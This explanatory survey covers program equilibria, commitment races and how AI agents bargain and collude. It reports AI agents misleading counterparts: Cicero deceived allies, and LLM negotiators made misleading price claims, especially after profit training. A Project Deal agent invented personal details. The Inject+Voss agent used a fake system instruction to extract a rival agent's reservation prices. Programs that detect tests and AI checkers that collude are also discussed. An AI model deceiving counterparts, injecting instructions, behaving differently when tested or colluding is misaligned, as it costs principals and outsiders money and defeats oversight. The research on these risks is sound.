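The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. Players can use readable commitments to support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff, even if they play only once.

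In practice, this equilibrium is fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher who works on program games, explains in the podcast interview AXRP's *49* (2026) that one stray space in the code can make two such programs defect against each other. The same happens if one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Developers can avoid this by agreeing on the code in advance, but that is harder when they write complicated programs independently.

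A sturdier kind of program cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of such a program will cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, even though the reasoning seems circular. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that such proofs may be difficult or impossible to find when the opponent is a large neural network.

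In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld proposed a program that runs its opponent instead of proving things about it. It does the following.

1. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result.

When two copies meet, A's program usually simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on. Each new layer has an independent 5% chance of cooperating without simulating further, so the simulations eventually end. The chance of getting through 100 layers without stopping is about 0.6% (0.95^100), and it approaches zero as the number of layers grows. When one layer cooperates, the layer above copies it, and so on up to the real game, so two copies always cooperate.

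Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time against a program that always defects. The defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20, well below the 3 it would earn by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat because both start from cooperation and then copy the other player's move from the "last round". According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld's program also forms a cooperative equilibrium with a program that relies on proofs.

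*A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions that the program can take a long time to run. With a 5% chance of stopping, it needs 19 simulations on average, and with a 1% chance it needs 99. A higher chance saves computing time but makes the program cooperate with defectors more often.

With three players, the simulations may never end, because each program has two others to simulate. If a program has a 5% chance of acting without simulating the others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many layers of simulation remain, and each program passes on a shortened version of it, so every simulation is closer to the end than the one that started it. These programs can support nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, whereas no program that relies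 on simulation can support the full range without shared random numbers.

### How much the programs need to see

A company might publish the code that controls its agent's decisions, but it will often reveal much less, such as only which model the agent uses. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that have only partial information about each other.

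They proved that partial information doesn't help if both players can make undetectable changes. This means each player can replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to its opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. The opponent can't reward or punish a difference it can't see, so the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

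Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations of eight simple programs. Each program received a signal that narrowed down which of the eight it faced. It cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing a program it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed.

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. Under one kind of signal, when programs needed to be 80% sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed to be only 50% sure cooperated from 0.14, while those that needed certainty required full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and the signals, so they aren't estimates for real agents.

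Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in these games as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. On this view, a designer may want to limit what such systems can learn about one another.

### Tests with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand this kind of code and write their own. They first asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all of its first ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the class names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

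A correct answer in this test doesn't establish that a program is a safe partner. Tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates behave identically against a partner that always cooperates, but only tit-for-tat would punish a defection. To work out which defections would go unpunished, a model would also have to predict how the program responds to them.

In the second experiment, agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. Before each new match, an agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own.

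The deceptive agents wrote programs that tried to mislead the opponent, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. Agents of every type did best against the cooperative ones, which were exploited only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model which type of agent would spread in a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable. In the Coin Game, the payoff-maximising agents took over.

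The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat. Agents still responded to earlier matches when they rewrote their programs, but the cooperation seems to have depended more on repeated play than on commitments that opponents could read in the code. To test program equilibrium, the agents would have to play only once.

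Language models might also help agents read code that is too complicated for formal proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. An agent would then have to consider that the interpreter might make mistakes, or that the other agent might have written its code to mislead the interpreter.

### Controlling how others see you

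An agent that appears committed to cooperating can earn 5 by defecting against a partner that trusts it. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

Running a program gives better evidence of whether it will cooperate than searching its code for words, but only if the program can't distinguish a simulation from the real game. A program that could tell the difference would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems that recognise when someone is testing them. Publishing an agent's code doesn't solve the problem either, unless others can verify that the agent is running it.

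Agents can also gain by appearing committed to a threat. Consider the game of chicken again. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. Each driver loses 100 in a crash and gets 0 if both swerve. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, the expected payoff is −p for swerving and (1 − p) − 100p for going straight. Swerving is better whenever p is above 1%, so a driver who can create even a small suspicion that they will go straight can make the other swerve.

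*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a further danger of real commitments. It considers agents that choose whatever has the best consequences from now on, regardless of whether someone's earlier bad behaviour limited their options. If A has already fixed its steering wheel, such an agent swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 100. A therefore gains by committing first. But B can predict this and has the same reason to commit first, so each tries to act earlier than the other.

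The race to commit first can also discourage agents from learning about each other. If B finds out that A has committed, B's best reply is to give way, so B may prefer to commit before it finds out. Both may then commit while they know very little, and discover too late that their commitments conflict. Being good at prediction can even weaken B's position, because A gains nothing from a commitment that B can't foresee or observe.

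One possible defence is to refuse to reward this kind of pressure. If B will give way only to agents that accept a fair outcome, A has no reason to commit to an unfair one. But A and B may disagree about what is fair, and their refusals can then conflict as badly as two threats. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster.

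### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a way to reduce the damage when commitments conflict. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement guarantees that nobody ends up worse off than under the original arrangement, whatever its outcome would have been, so the players don't need to agree on how likely each outcome was.

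*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes how programs that read each other's code could reach lasting agreements. Each player submits a default program and a rule for improving on the result.

1. They work out what would happen if every player followed its default program.
2. They apply each player's rule to that outcome.
3. If all the rules give the same Pareto improvement, every program plays its part in it.
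4. Otherwise, every program follows its default.

In the game of chicken, the rule might be that both drivers swerve if both would go straight by default. Each then gets 0 instead of −100, and no other outcome changes. An agent can attach such a rule even to an early commitment, because the rule takes effect only when it leaves nobody worse off.

The guarantee compares outcomes for the same default programs, but the rule may change which defaults the players choose. Once a crash does no harm, going straight is better than swerving whatever the other driver does. Both players then have a reason to submit tougher defaults, which is dangerous if either might meet an opponent without the rule. A rule that reduces the harm of a crash by less keeps more of the deterrent. If it replaced the crash with an outcome worth −50 to each driver, swerving would still be better whenever the chance of facing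 a driver who goes straight was above 2%.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original version, the principals instruct their agents to treat the less harmful outcome as if it were the original one, so that the agents bargain as they would have before. This removes the incentive to bargain harder only if each principal can verify the other's instructions. The principals also have to choose the same improvement, so they still have to bargain over which to use when one is better for A and another for B.

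## How AI agents bargain, and who gains

Suppose a seller's agent has an item that cost its principal 40, and a buyer's agent acts for someone who values it at 100. Any price between 40 and 100 leaves both principals better off, and their gains always add up to 60. At a price of 70, for example, each gains 30. Both agents want a deal, but the seller's agent wants a higher price and the buyer's agent wants a lower one.

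### How bargaining divides the gain

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing such a gain. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) lists the four conditions behind it. First, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Second, players in identical positions gain equally. Third, changing the units that measure a player's payoff doesn't change the outcome. Fourth, removing an option that the players wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome either.

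Only one outcome meets all four conditions, and theorists call it the Nash bargaining solution. It maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each would get without a deal. At a price of 70 the product is 30 × 30 = 900, while at 60 it is 40 × 20 = 800. A good alternative helps a bargainer even if it never uses it. If the buyer could get the same item elsewhere for 90, it would never pay this seller more than that, and the solution would fall from 70 to 65.

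Nash's rule describes an outcome but not how the players reach it. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a procedure in which they take turns making offers and each round of delay makes a deal less valuable. Suppose each round of delay reduces each side's gain by 10%, and call the proposer's share of the gain x.

1. If the buyer refuses the seller's offer, the buyer proposes next and gets x. After the delay, that is worth 0.9x.
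2. The seller therefore has to offer the buyer 0.9x now, and keeps 1 − 0.9x.
3. The seller is the proposer, so its share is also x. Solving x = 1 − 0.9x gives about 53%.

The seller gets about 31.6 of the 60, at a price of 71.6. If the buyer proposes first, the price is 68.4. Both prices approach 70 as the loss from delay shrinks. But if each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 20% for the buyer and only 10% for the seller, a seller who proposes first gets about 71% of the gain, and the price rises to 83.

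Patience is also an advantage in real bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers paid lower prices.

### Why private information can destroy a deal

Both theories assume that the players know each other's reservation prices. If the seller doesn't know the buyer's, the buyer can gain by hiding it. Suppose the buyer convinces the seller that it would pay at most 80. An even split of the apparent gain then gives a price of 60, so the buyer gains 40 and the seller 20. The deception changes how the joint gain of 60 is divided, but not its size.

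The seller has the same incentive to exaggerate its cost. If it claims a cost of 75 while the buyer claims a value of 65, no price satisfies both claims. If neither backs down, they make no deal and lose the whole 60.

An outsider could try to prevent this by charging the buyer whatever cost the seller reports and paying the seller whatever value the buyer reports. Neither could then improve its price by lying. But in the worked sale the buyer would pay 40 and the seller would receive 100, so the outsider would have to contribute 60.

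Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes ahead if trade is voluntary and no outsider contributes money. Their theorem applies when each side has private information and neither can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists.

How much is lost depends on how likely each possible cost and value is. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are private, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both sides submit a sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found in 1983, the buyer bids two thirds of its value plus 8.3, and the seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus 25. With a value of 100 and a cost of 40, the buyer bids 75, the seller asks for 51.7, and they trade at 63.3. If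 the value is 60 instead, the buyer bids only 48.3, so they don't trade and they miss a gain of 20. They trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, so about 16% of the possible gains are lost on average. No voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better in this case.

Some failed deals are avoidable despite the theorem. If both sides know that the seller's cost is at most 70 and the buyer's value is at least 70, they can trade at 70 without either side losing.

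When only the price is in dispute, an agent can increase the joint gain only by closing a worthwhile deal that might otherwise fail. When other terms are negotiable too, it can also add terms that are worth more to one side than they cost the other. For example, if delivery this week is worth 15 to the buyer and costs the seller 5, including it raises the joint gain from 60 to 70. An agent that understands what its counterpart wants can find such terms.

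### Theory of mind in Colored Trails

Researchers study exchanges of this kind with a board game called Colored Trails. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) simulated a version with three players, who start in the middle of a five-by-five board of coloured tiles. Each player has four coloured chips and a goal tile, and uses up a chip of the matching colour to step onto a tile. A player scores 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each step short of it, and gains 5 for each unused chip.

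Two players, the allocator and the competitor, each offer a third, the responder, a swap of chips. She accepts whichever offer is better for her, or neither. In one example, the allocator's starting chips would leave him with −15 points, and the responder's would leave her with −5. If they swap all their chips, he scores 50 and she scores 55. The competitor's offer would give her only 50, so she accepts the allocator's.

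An agent without theory of mind can learn from experience which offers the responder accepts. An agent with first-order theory of mind predicts what the other players are likely to do by imagining itself in their positions. De Weerd and colleagues found that first-order theory of mind helped little when the board, chips and goals were the same in every game, because the simpler agent could learn a good offer by trial and error. It helped much more when all of these changed from game to game, which made past offers a poor guide to what the responder would accept.

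The rules limit how an allocator can use theory of mind. An allocator gains from a trade only if the responder gains too, and it has to offer the responder at least as much as the competitor does. All the players can see one another's goals and chips, so an allocator can't profit by hiding its goal. The simulations therefore show how theory of mind helps agents find good trades and beat rivals, but they don't test whether it helps them exploit a partner.

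In the master's thesis *The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting*, Brok (2023) tested lying in a two-player negotiation with hidden goals. The players took turns making offers and could send messages, possibly false, about where their goals were. Agents that could lie did no better overall than honest ones, and deeper theory of mind helped more than the ability to lie.

One likely reason is that a player who lies about its goal invites offers of chips it can't use, whereas a buyer who understates what an item is worth to it still gets that item, for less.

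### From Cicero to language-model negotiators

Cicero, which Meta's researchers presented in 2022, was an early sign that an AI system could negotiate with people in ordinary language. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. According to Bergemann and colleagues, it combined a language model with a planning module that proposed joint actions, and it played at a human level. Its developers tried to make it honest, but Park and colleagues later documented games in which it misled its allies.

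More recent negotiating agents often use one language model both to plan and to talk. Bergemann and colleagues held a tournament of 15,000 negotiations, each up to ten rounds long, among five such models from 2025. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. A worthwhile deal existed for 400 of the products. For the other 200, the seller's cost was above the buyer's value, so any deal would hurt at least one side.

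The agents negotiated in ordinary messages but made binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers could calculate each side's gain exactly. The table covers the 400 products for which a worthwhile deal was possible, and its figures are averages over all opponents. The shares are based only on negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Share of gain as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share of gain as seller | Deals closed as seller |
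|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

With these shares, a buyer in the example sale would pay about 72 with o3 as its agent and about 85 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the most one-sided pairing, with Flash buying from o3, the price would be 93.

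The best agent, o3, raised the joint gain a little by closing more deals, but it profited mainly by taking a larger share. Counting failed negotiations as zero, o3 captured 46% of the possible gain as a buyer, while Flash captured 21%. If Flash had kept its usual terms but closed as many deals as o3, it would have captured only about 24%.

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and then conceded faster than any of them. In the worked sale, it would open at 122, more than the item is worth to the buyer. As a buyer, Flash gave up two thirds of its remaining margin in each round, the most of any buyer, and had the most failed negotiations. An extreme opening price can lead the buyer to overestimate the seller's cost, even though it isn't a false statement. The tournament measured prices and agreements, not honesty, and involved no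 real principals.

The setup may have exaggerated the differences between models, because the prompts advised all the agents to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, and some models may have followed that advice better than others. Sellers also had an advantage because they always named the first price. When o3 played against itself, the seller took 68% of the gain.

Some of the weaker agents accepted deals that lost their principals money. When o3 was the buyer and no worthwhile deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold below its cost in 11.5% of negotiations and Flash in 9.5%. Across all sellers, o3 obtained a below-cost deal 5% of the time, while no other buyer did so more than 0.4% of the time. These sales reduce the joint gain. If the seller's cost is 40, the buyer's value is 30 and the price is 25, the buyer gains 5 and the seller loses 15, a joint loss of 10.

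### Newer and specially trained negotiators

Newer models still differ in how well they bargain. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has 18 models run a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range with suppliers, and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. The choice of model mattered much more than the supplier's bargaining style. Every model reached agreement in at least 96% of the negotiations it finished with honest suppliers, so the models differed mainly in the price they got.

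*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a different result from simulated supply-chain bargaining. Using a more capable model as the buyer led to more balanced outcomes rather than a larger share for the buyer, so greater general ability doesn't necessarily make a model a tougher bargainer.

Training a model specifically to bargain can matter more than its size. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter buyer trained this way negotiated with a GPT-5.4 seller, which was not used in its training. The buyer scored 0.41 on a measure of how much of the gain it captured, while the best buyer without this training, also GPT-5.4, scored 0.18.

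Bergemann and colleagues first trained small Qwen3 models to imitate another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled the small models' share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought back the lost deals but took away some of the extra share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which didn't distinguish between walking away from a bad deal and accepting one.

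### Whether lying pays

Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured honesty directly. Two copies of the same model bargained over a cheap everyday product, such as rice or soap, for up to six rounds. In each round, both sent a message and a price. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B in 320 negotiations each.

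The lowest price the seller would accept was always below the highest the buyer would pay, so every negotiation could end in a deal that benefited both, and at least 97.5% did in every condition. In some negotiations, one agent knew both limits while the other knew only its own and the range in which the other limit fell. In theory, the informed agent should take most of the gain, but it got only 28% to 42%, regardless of which model played or which side was informed.

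The researchers think this happened because the uninformed agent opened with an extreme offer and the informed agent moved towards it. In the example sale, a seller who knows the item is worth 100 to the buyer could hold out for 95, but these sellers responded to a low opening bid by accepting less.

The informed agents also misled their counterparts. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness), and their averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for "misleading but technically true", which was 1. One seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. In a negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one.

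The informed agents didn't get the larger share despite using these tactics, though they might have got even less without them. The experiment also can't show whether a deceptive model beats an honest one, because each model played against itself. When nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, a model's average share across both roles must be close to half, however honest it is.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit. When they trained only the buyer, the price moved in the buyer's favour by about 45% of the joint gain, which would be 27 in the worked sale, and the buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35. Trained sellers also got better prices, and their honesty scores fell by up to 0.72. In one case, the average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer lost money on average.

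When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, the joint gain fell by up to 14% of the amount available, partly because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The agents' messages stayed bland and polite while their price offers became tougher, so a principal who read only the conversation would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

### Warmth, dominance and trickery

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts rather than models. In a competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that took part in 180,098 negotiations, including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and for dominance (assertive pursuit of one's own interests).

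Warm agents claimed more value for themselves and created more value jointly, because they reached more deals. In negotiations that ended in agreement, though, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they closed a deal but were less likely to close one.

In the worked sale, a seller who gets 80 but closes only 70% of deals gains an average of 28 per negotiation. A seller who settles for 72 and closes 95% gains an average of 30.4, and the average joint gain rises from 42 to 57. Both sides gain more on average with the second seller, even though that seller takes a smaller share of each deal.

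The results are correlations, and the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways. The two traits can also work together. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a successful agent called Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. Other agents often walked away from a ruthless agent called The Art of the Deal.

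Another agent, Inject+Voss, did well by using prompt injection. It sent its counterpart a fake system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that it wouldn't see the answers. In the worked sale, a buyer's agent that fell for this would reveal that it could pay 100, and the seller could then ask for 99. This trick increases the attacker's share without increasing the joint gain.

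The competition couldn't show whether a principal would notice such a loss. Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents rate the counterparts' satisfaction, and these ratings correlated with human ones at 0.58. But a counterpart can be satisfied with a negotiation that cost its principal money.

*PieArena* (2026) compares agents with people on business-school negotiation cases and reports that leading agents perform at the level of MBA students. It draws on 167 human sessions at an elite business school and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents.

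### Agents trading for real people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Agents then bargained without human help, with a budget of $100 each. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

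This was one of four versions that ran at the same time. In two, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The participants didn't know about the difference, so Anthropic could compare the results when different models represented the same people.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same person sold the same broken bike to the same buyer in two markets, for $38 with Haiku as the seller's agent and $65 with Opus.

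A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, but Opus also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku, which may have increased the joint gain. Some of those deals may instead have replaced deals that people with Haiku would have made, because each item could sell only once. Anthropic did not find a statistically significant increase in the chance that an item would sell.

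Anthropic didn't measure whether agents misled each other about prices, but at least one agent made up personal details, telling its counterpart that it had been busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the role of a person online.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, don't seem to have noticed their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That difference could easily be chance, but with so few people the survey could also have missed a real preference. Participants saw their results from all four markets side by side, which people using agents in a real market normally couldn't do.

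In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its prices or its chance of selling. This contrasts with the prompt-writing competition, though Anthropic's market was a friendly one among colleagues. Models may also follow such instructions only partly. In Yadav and colleagues' ultimatum games, agents told to be greedy or selfless behaved less extremely than expected, and the researchers suspect this is because models are trained to suit human preferences.

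Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller gap in simulated retail sales, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. Even that can take much of a buyer's gain when the price is close to what the buyer thinks the item is worth. For example, a buyer who values an item at 72 gains 2 by paying 70, and a 2% higher price would reduce that gain by 1.40.

Stanford HAI describes an agent that had a $500 budget for an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. The buyer it represented could have caught the mistake by comparing the price with the budget. But a buyer willing to pay up to 100 can't tell from the same comparison that its agent paid 85 for something a better agent would have bought for 72.

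## When an agreement harms people outside it

In the sale of an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 100 to the buyer, everyone the price affected had an agent in the negotiation. But when two sellers make an agreement with each other, the buyers who will pay for it may have no part in the negotiation.

### How a cartel destroys value

Suppose two sellers make the same product at a cost of 2 per unit, and buyers want 12 − P units at a price of P. At a price of 2, buyers purchase 10 units. The first is worth almost 12 to its buyer and the last is worth 2. Consumer surplus is the total value of the units to buyers minus the total they pay. Here it is the area of a triangle 10 wide and 10 high, which is 50.

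If the sellers compete on price, they undercut each other until the price reaches 2 and neither makes a profit. If they form a cartel, they choose the price that maximises their joint profit, (P − 2)(12 − P). This profit is zero at prices of 2 and 12 and highest halfway between them, at 7.

| | Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 2 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
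| Cartel | 7 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

The sellers gain 25 and the buyers lose 37.5. The sellers' gain comes from charging buyers 5 more for each of the 5 units they still sell. The other 12.5 of the buyers' loss goes to nobody, because it is what buyers used to gain from 5 units that they valued at between 2 and 7 and no longer buy. No agreement on price could be better for the sellers, and the threat of future punishment can keep them from undercutting each other.

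Suppose instead that one seller agrees with a haulier on a cheaper delivery route, which cuts the seller's unit cost to 1. The seller charges just under 2 and sells all 10 units, so it and the haulier have about 10 to share. Buyers pay no more than before, and the other seller loses no profit because it wasn't making any.

An agreement can also raise the total and still harm outsiders. If forming the cartel cut the sellers' unit cost from 2 to zero, their best price would be 6. They would earn 36 and consumer surplus would be 18. The total would rise from 50 to 54, but buyers would lose 32.

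### Who loses, and when

An agreement can harm outsiders only if it affects their payoffs and the agents' goals give their losses too little weight to stop the deal. Outsiders are most exposed when they also take no part in the negotiation and can't respond to the result. If buyers could get the product from a third seller at 2, the cartel couldn't charge 7.

An agreement can harm people outside it even when the agents have no reason to compete. Most definitions of collusion concern agents that would otherwise be rivals, but Hammond and colleagues also include agents whose interests are compatible and whose cooperation is undesirable, which they call "jointly misaligned".

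The possible victims differ in what they can do about an agreement.

| Who loses | How | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They pay more or go without | Buy from a seller outside the agreement |
| Rivals | They lose sales, or the parties refuse to deal with them | Offer better terms, or form an alliance of their own |
| Excluded bargainers | They get no share of something they could have shared | Make one of the parties a better offer before it signs |
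| The agents' own principals | Their agents serve each other instead | Replace the agent, if they notice |

A rival's loss doesn't show that an agreement is bad. If the seller without the haulier had been making a profit, it would have lost sales to the cheaper route, but the product would still have become cheaper to supply. Dafoe and colleagues point out that competition encourages effort, reveals private information and helps put resources to good use. Societies therefore ban some cooperation that would undermine competition. For example, students aren't allowed to share answers in an exam, and a journal's reviewers aren't allowed to ask authors for money.

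### Whether outsiders could pay the parties to stop

The economist Ronald Coase set out the best-known reason for optimism in 1960. The cartel costs buyers 37.5 and earns the sellers only 25, so the buyers could offer the sellers 30 to keep the price at 2. Both would then be better off than under the cartel, the sellers by 5 and the buyers by 7.5.

According to the Coase theorem, if everyone's rights are clear and bargaining costs little enough, the parties will reach the outcome with the highest total value, whoever holds the rights. If the law let buyers forbid the cartel, the sellers would have to pay them at least 37.5 for permission, which is more than the cartel is worth to the sellers. The price would be 2 whichever side held the right.

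But the theorem concerns the total and doesn't protect the buyers. Without a legal right to stop the cartel, they pay an extra 30 to keep the price they already had. Sellers would even have a reason to threaten to form cartels that they couldn't have held together.

Buyers may also fail to raise the money. If 1,000 buyers share the payment equally, each pays 0.03 to avoid a loss of 0.0375. A buyer who doesn't pay saves 0.03 and still gets the low price if the others pay, and every buyer can reason this way. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) notes that Coase himself accepted that private bargaining breaks down when many people are involved.

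AI agents might make such bargaining much cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that agents that search, negotiate and trade for people will cut transaction costs dramatically. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, is hopeful about decentralised coordination in a world with highly capable AI. If every buyer had an agent, collecting 0.03 from each might be practical. But an agent that serves a buyer has the same reason to withhold the money as the buyer does. The agents could sign a contract under which each pays only if all the others do, but then any one of them could refuse to sign until the others covered its share.

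Sometimes easy negotiation doesn't help at all. *The AI Layoff Trap* models firms that replace workers with AI, where each firm's automation harms the other firms through the product market. Workers can bargain for severance pay, which makes automation less attractive but doesn't address the harm that firms do to each other. The firms can't solve the problem among themselves either, because each gains by automating more than it promised and the others can't verify how much it has automated.

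The theorem requires that the parties can enforce their agreement. This model drops that assumption, so it limits where the theorem applies without refuting it. Buyers can check a price, but they can't pay sellers to give up an agreement they don't know about, and colluding sellers usually have good reason to keep theirs secret.

### Three agents and a majority vote

Three parties may fail to settle even if they can negotiate freely and have full information. Suppose agents A, B and C must divide 100 by majority vote. A and B agree to take 50 each and leave C with nothing. C then offers A 60 and keeps 40, which is better for both A and C. B, now left out, offers C 50, and so on.

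No division of the 100 among the three agents is stable. Any two agents can take the whole 100, so a pair with less than 100 between them will leave for a better deal. A stable division would therefore have to give each pair at least 100, and the three pairs' holdings would add up to at least 300. But each agent belongs to two pairs, so that sum is twice the total, or 200. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the core, and here the core is empty.

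The same problem affects Coase's argument. In *Transaction costs can encourage Coasean bargaining*, Robson shows that bargaining among three parties in Coase's setting is equivalent to an uneven version of this majority game, and that the Coase theorem fails exactly when the core is empty. Robson estimates that the theorem holds more than 80% of the time.

Robson also finds that the right transaction costs can make an unstable bargain stable. If two agents had to spend 40 of the 100 available to make a deal without the third, they would have only 60 to share. An equal three-way division already gives each pair 66.7, so nobody would leave it. AI agents that made side deals cheaper could therefore break up an agreement that included everyone.

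Because any agent can end up with nothing, each one's bargaining position depends on what the others expect to happen if they refuse its offer. Suppose B thinks that if it refuses A's offer, there is a 50% chance that A and C will make a deal without it. Otherwise, B expects to split the 100 equally with C. B therefore expects 25 from refusing and will accept anything above that. If A convinces B that the chance of a deal between A and C is 80%, B will accept anything above 10. A may do this honestly, for example by showing B a real offer from C.

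C would like to tell B the opposite but may not know what A has said. B can partly protect itself by asking why A is still talking to it, since A would not need B if C were offering better terms.

A binding contract between A and B ends the cycle and leaves C with nothing. C loses the 33.3 it would have received from an equal split, although the contract, unlike the cartel, doesn't reduce the total. Every agent therefore has a reason to sign quickly, before the other two sign with each other.

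### Offering language models a way to collude

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) used two four-player games to test whether language models would join a secret alliance after reading that it was unfair to others.

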